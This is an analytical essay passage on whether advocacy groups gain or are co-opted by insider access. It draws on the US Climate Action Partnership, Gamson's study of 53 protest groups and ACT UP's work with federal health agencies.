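In January 2007, four American environmental organizations and ten large companies launched the US Climate Action Partnership. Its members included the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, General Electric, Duke Energy and BP's American arm. The partnership asked Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Environmentalists hoped that a plan endorsed by big business would attract Republicans, and the companies wanted a say in rules they thought were coming anyway.

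Their blueprint of January 2009 shaped the Waxman-Markey bill, which aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. To win support, its sponsors offered about 85% of the permits free at first. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so four members could have defeated it by changing sides. In February 2010, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership. That July, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on a broad climate bill because he couldn't find 60 votes.

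In the best-known diagnosis, *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the environmental groups had prepared for a bargain among insiders while Republican politics was changing. Conservative organizations and media had spent years persuading Republican voters that climate change was a hoax or an excuse for taxes. By 2009, a Republican senator who compromised risked losing his seat to a challenger from the right, and a letter from General Electric couldn't protect him. Campaigners for health reform had built a network of unions and local groups across the country, but the climate campaign relied on advertising and had few people to call on in the states that mattered. Skocpol wanted the next plan to send money from permits directly to citizens, so that voters would have a benefit to defend.

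Joe Romm, a former Energy Department official who wrote about climate policy, replied that Skocpol put too little blame on President Obama for failing to fight for the bill. Others blamed the recession, the decision to pass health reform first, and the Senate's 60-vote rule. The comparison with health care also supports Skocpol's argument less than it seems to. Health reform got its 60 votes in December 2009 without any Republican votes, just before Democrats lost their sixtieth seat. The climate bill needed Republicans because several Democrats from coal and industrial states wouldn't support it, and a national movement might not have changed their minds.

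Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) compared companies' lobbying with how much each stood to gain or lose from the Waxman-Markey bill, and estimated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law by about 13 percentage points. This supports part of Skocpol's case, since the bill's opponents lobbied more effectively than its supporters, but it doesn't show whether marches would have made up the difference.

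The partnership probably helped in the House, where the margin was tiny. So its failure in the Senate is a poor argument for refusing to work with companies, but a strong one against relying on them. The environmental groups agreed early to generous terms for industry and got few obligations in return. Companies could leave when the politics changed, and some belonged to trade associations that fought the bill throughout. Before agreeing to free permits, the groups could at least have asked each partner to publicly oppose its trade association. Australia's Greens voted against a similar scheme seven months before Reid gave up, and they didn't get a lasting carbon price either.

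### Gamson's 53 groups

We can't learn from famous cases how often access brings results. The sociologist William Gamson tried to find out in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), using a sample of 53 American groups, including unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties, that had challenged a powerful opponent between 1800 and 1945.

Gamson measured two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, for example by consulting it, negotiating with it or giving its leaders official positions. It won new advantages if those people got what the group had sought for them, during the challenge or within fifteen years of its end. He didn't require proof that the group had caused the gains.

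| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 20 groups ("full response") | 5 groups ("co-optation") |
| **Not accepted** | 6 groups ("pre-emption") | 22 groups ("collapse") |

Of the 53 groups, 25 gained acceptance, and 80% of those also gained new advantages, compared with 21% of the rest. Eleven groups won one without the other. On these figures, co-optation (acceptance without new advantages) happened, but it was much less common than winning both or neither.

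Acceptance may not have caused the gains, since a union strong enough to force an employer to recognize it could also force the employer to raise wages. Five co-opted groups are also too small a sample to determine what made them different.

Gamson thought organization and tactics mattered. Groups with a central leadership did better, and so did those willing to use strikes or even force. Jack Goldstone disputed this in 1980, pointing out that groups which wanted to replace their opponents almost always failed, and that most of the apparent benefits of organization disappeared once those groups were excluded. Successes tended to come during national crises such as wars and depressions. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalyzed the data in 1992 and also found that groups that tried to displace an opponent were less likely to succeed, as were groups that split into factions.

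ACT UP fits parts of this pattern. It wanted to change the FDA and NIH rather than abolish them, and it made its gains during an emergency. But before it split, it had already won most of what its treatment experts wanted from the FDA, so the split can't have caused those gains. The split may have reduced what the movement later achieved on health care.

### Influence or co-optation?

Gamson's categories can mislead when they are applied to a single case. The environmental groups in the climate partnership won acceptance from large companies but didn't get a law, so they would count as co-opted in his table. But the companies had asked for the bill too, so its failure doesn't by itself show that the environmental groups were co-opted.

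Access is better judged by what the opponent did differently because of it. Harrington could point to studies of deadly infections that researchers had neglected until activists intervened, but also to objections on the HIV drug committee that nobody acted on. An AI evaluator working inside a company could keep a similar record of the changes she asked for, the company's answers and what it did next. If she made twenty serious requests in six months and the company accepted only those that didn't require it to give anything up, her access would not be worth much.

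Friendly relations don't necessarily prevent protest. Harrington and Staley dined with Fauci and still helped to lead a protest against his institute. According to an account that Epstein cites, Fauci expected activists to tone down their language once they had seats, and such requests deserve suspicion. Activists give up little by being polite in a meeting. But when ACT UP tried to keep researchers comfortable by stopping its own women from protesting, it gave up pressure that had helped to create the meetings. The women who lost their chance to speak weren't the ones who benefited.

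Insiders are less likely to notice this form of co-optation than any other, because their own access keeps improving. Harrington's colleagues could truthfully say that officials listened to them more each year, but a woman who couldn't get a diagnosis would not have said the same. An organization can check for this by asking people who don't attend the meetings what they have gained, and by sending different members to the meetings.

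Insiders also need a way to apply pressure if cooperation fails. Burroughs Wellcome cut its price after the lunch failed and the protesters returned, and cage-free campaigners could restart a campaign against a company that broke its word. The environmentalists in the climate partnership had no comparable threat to make when BP left. Advocates who can't organize a protest can still stay on good terms with people who can.

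Some of ACT UP's experts had only a few years to live, and they used the time to learn how drug trials worked, get into the meetings and change the rules. The women who wanted the moratorium had no more time than those experts. According to Schulman, all but one of the HIV-positive women in ACT UP had died by 2001.
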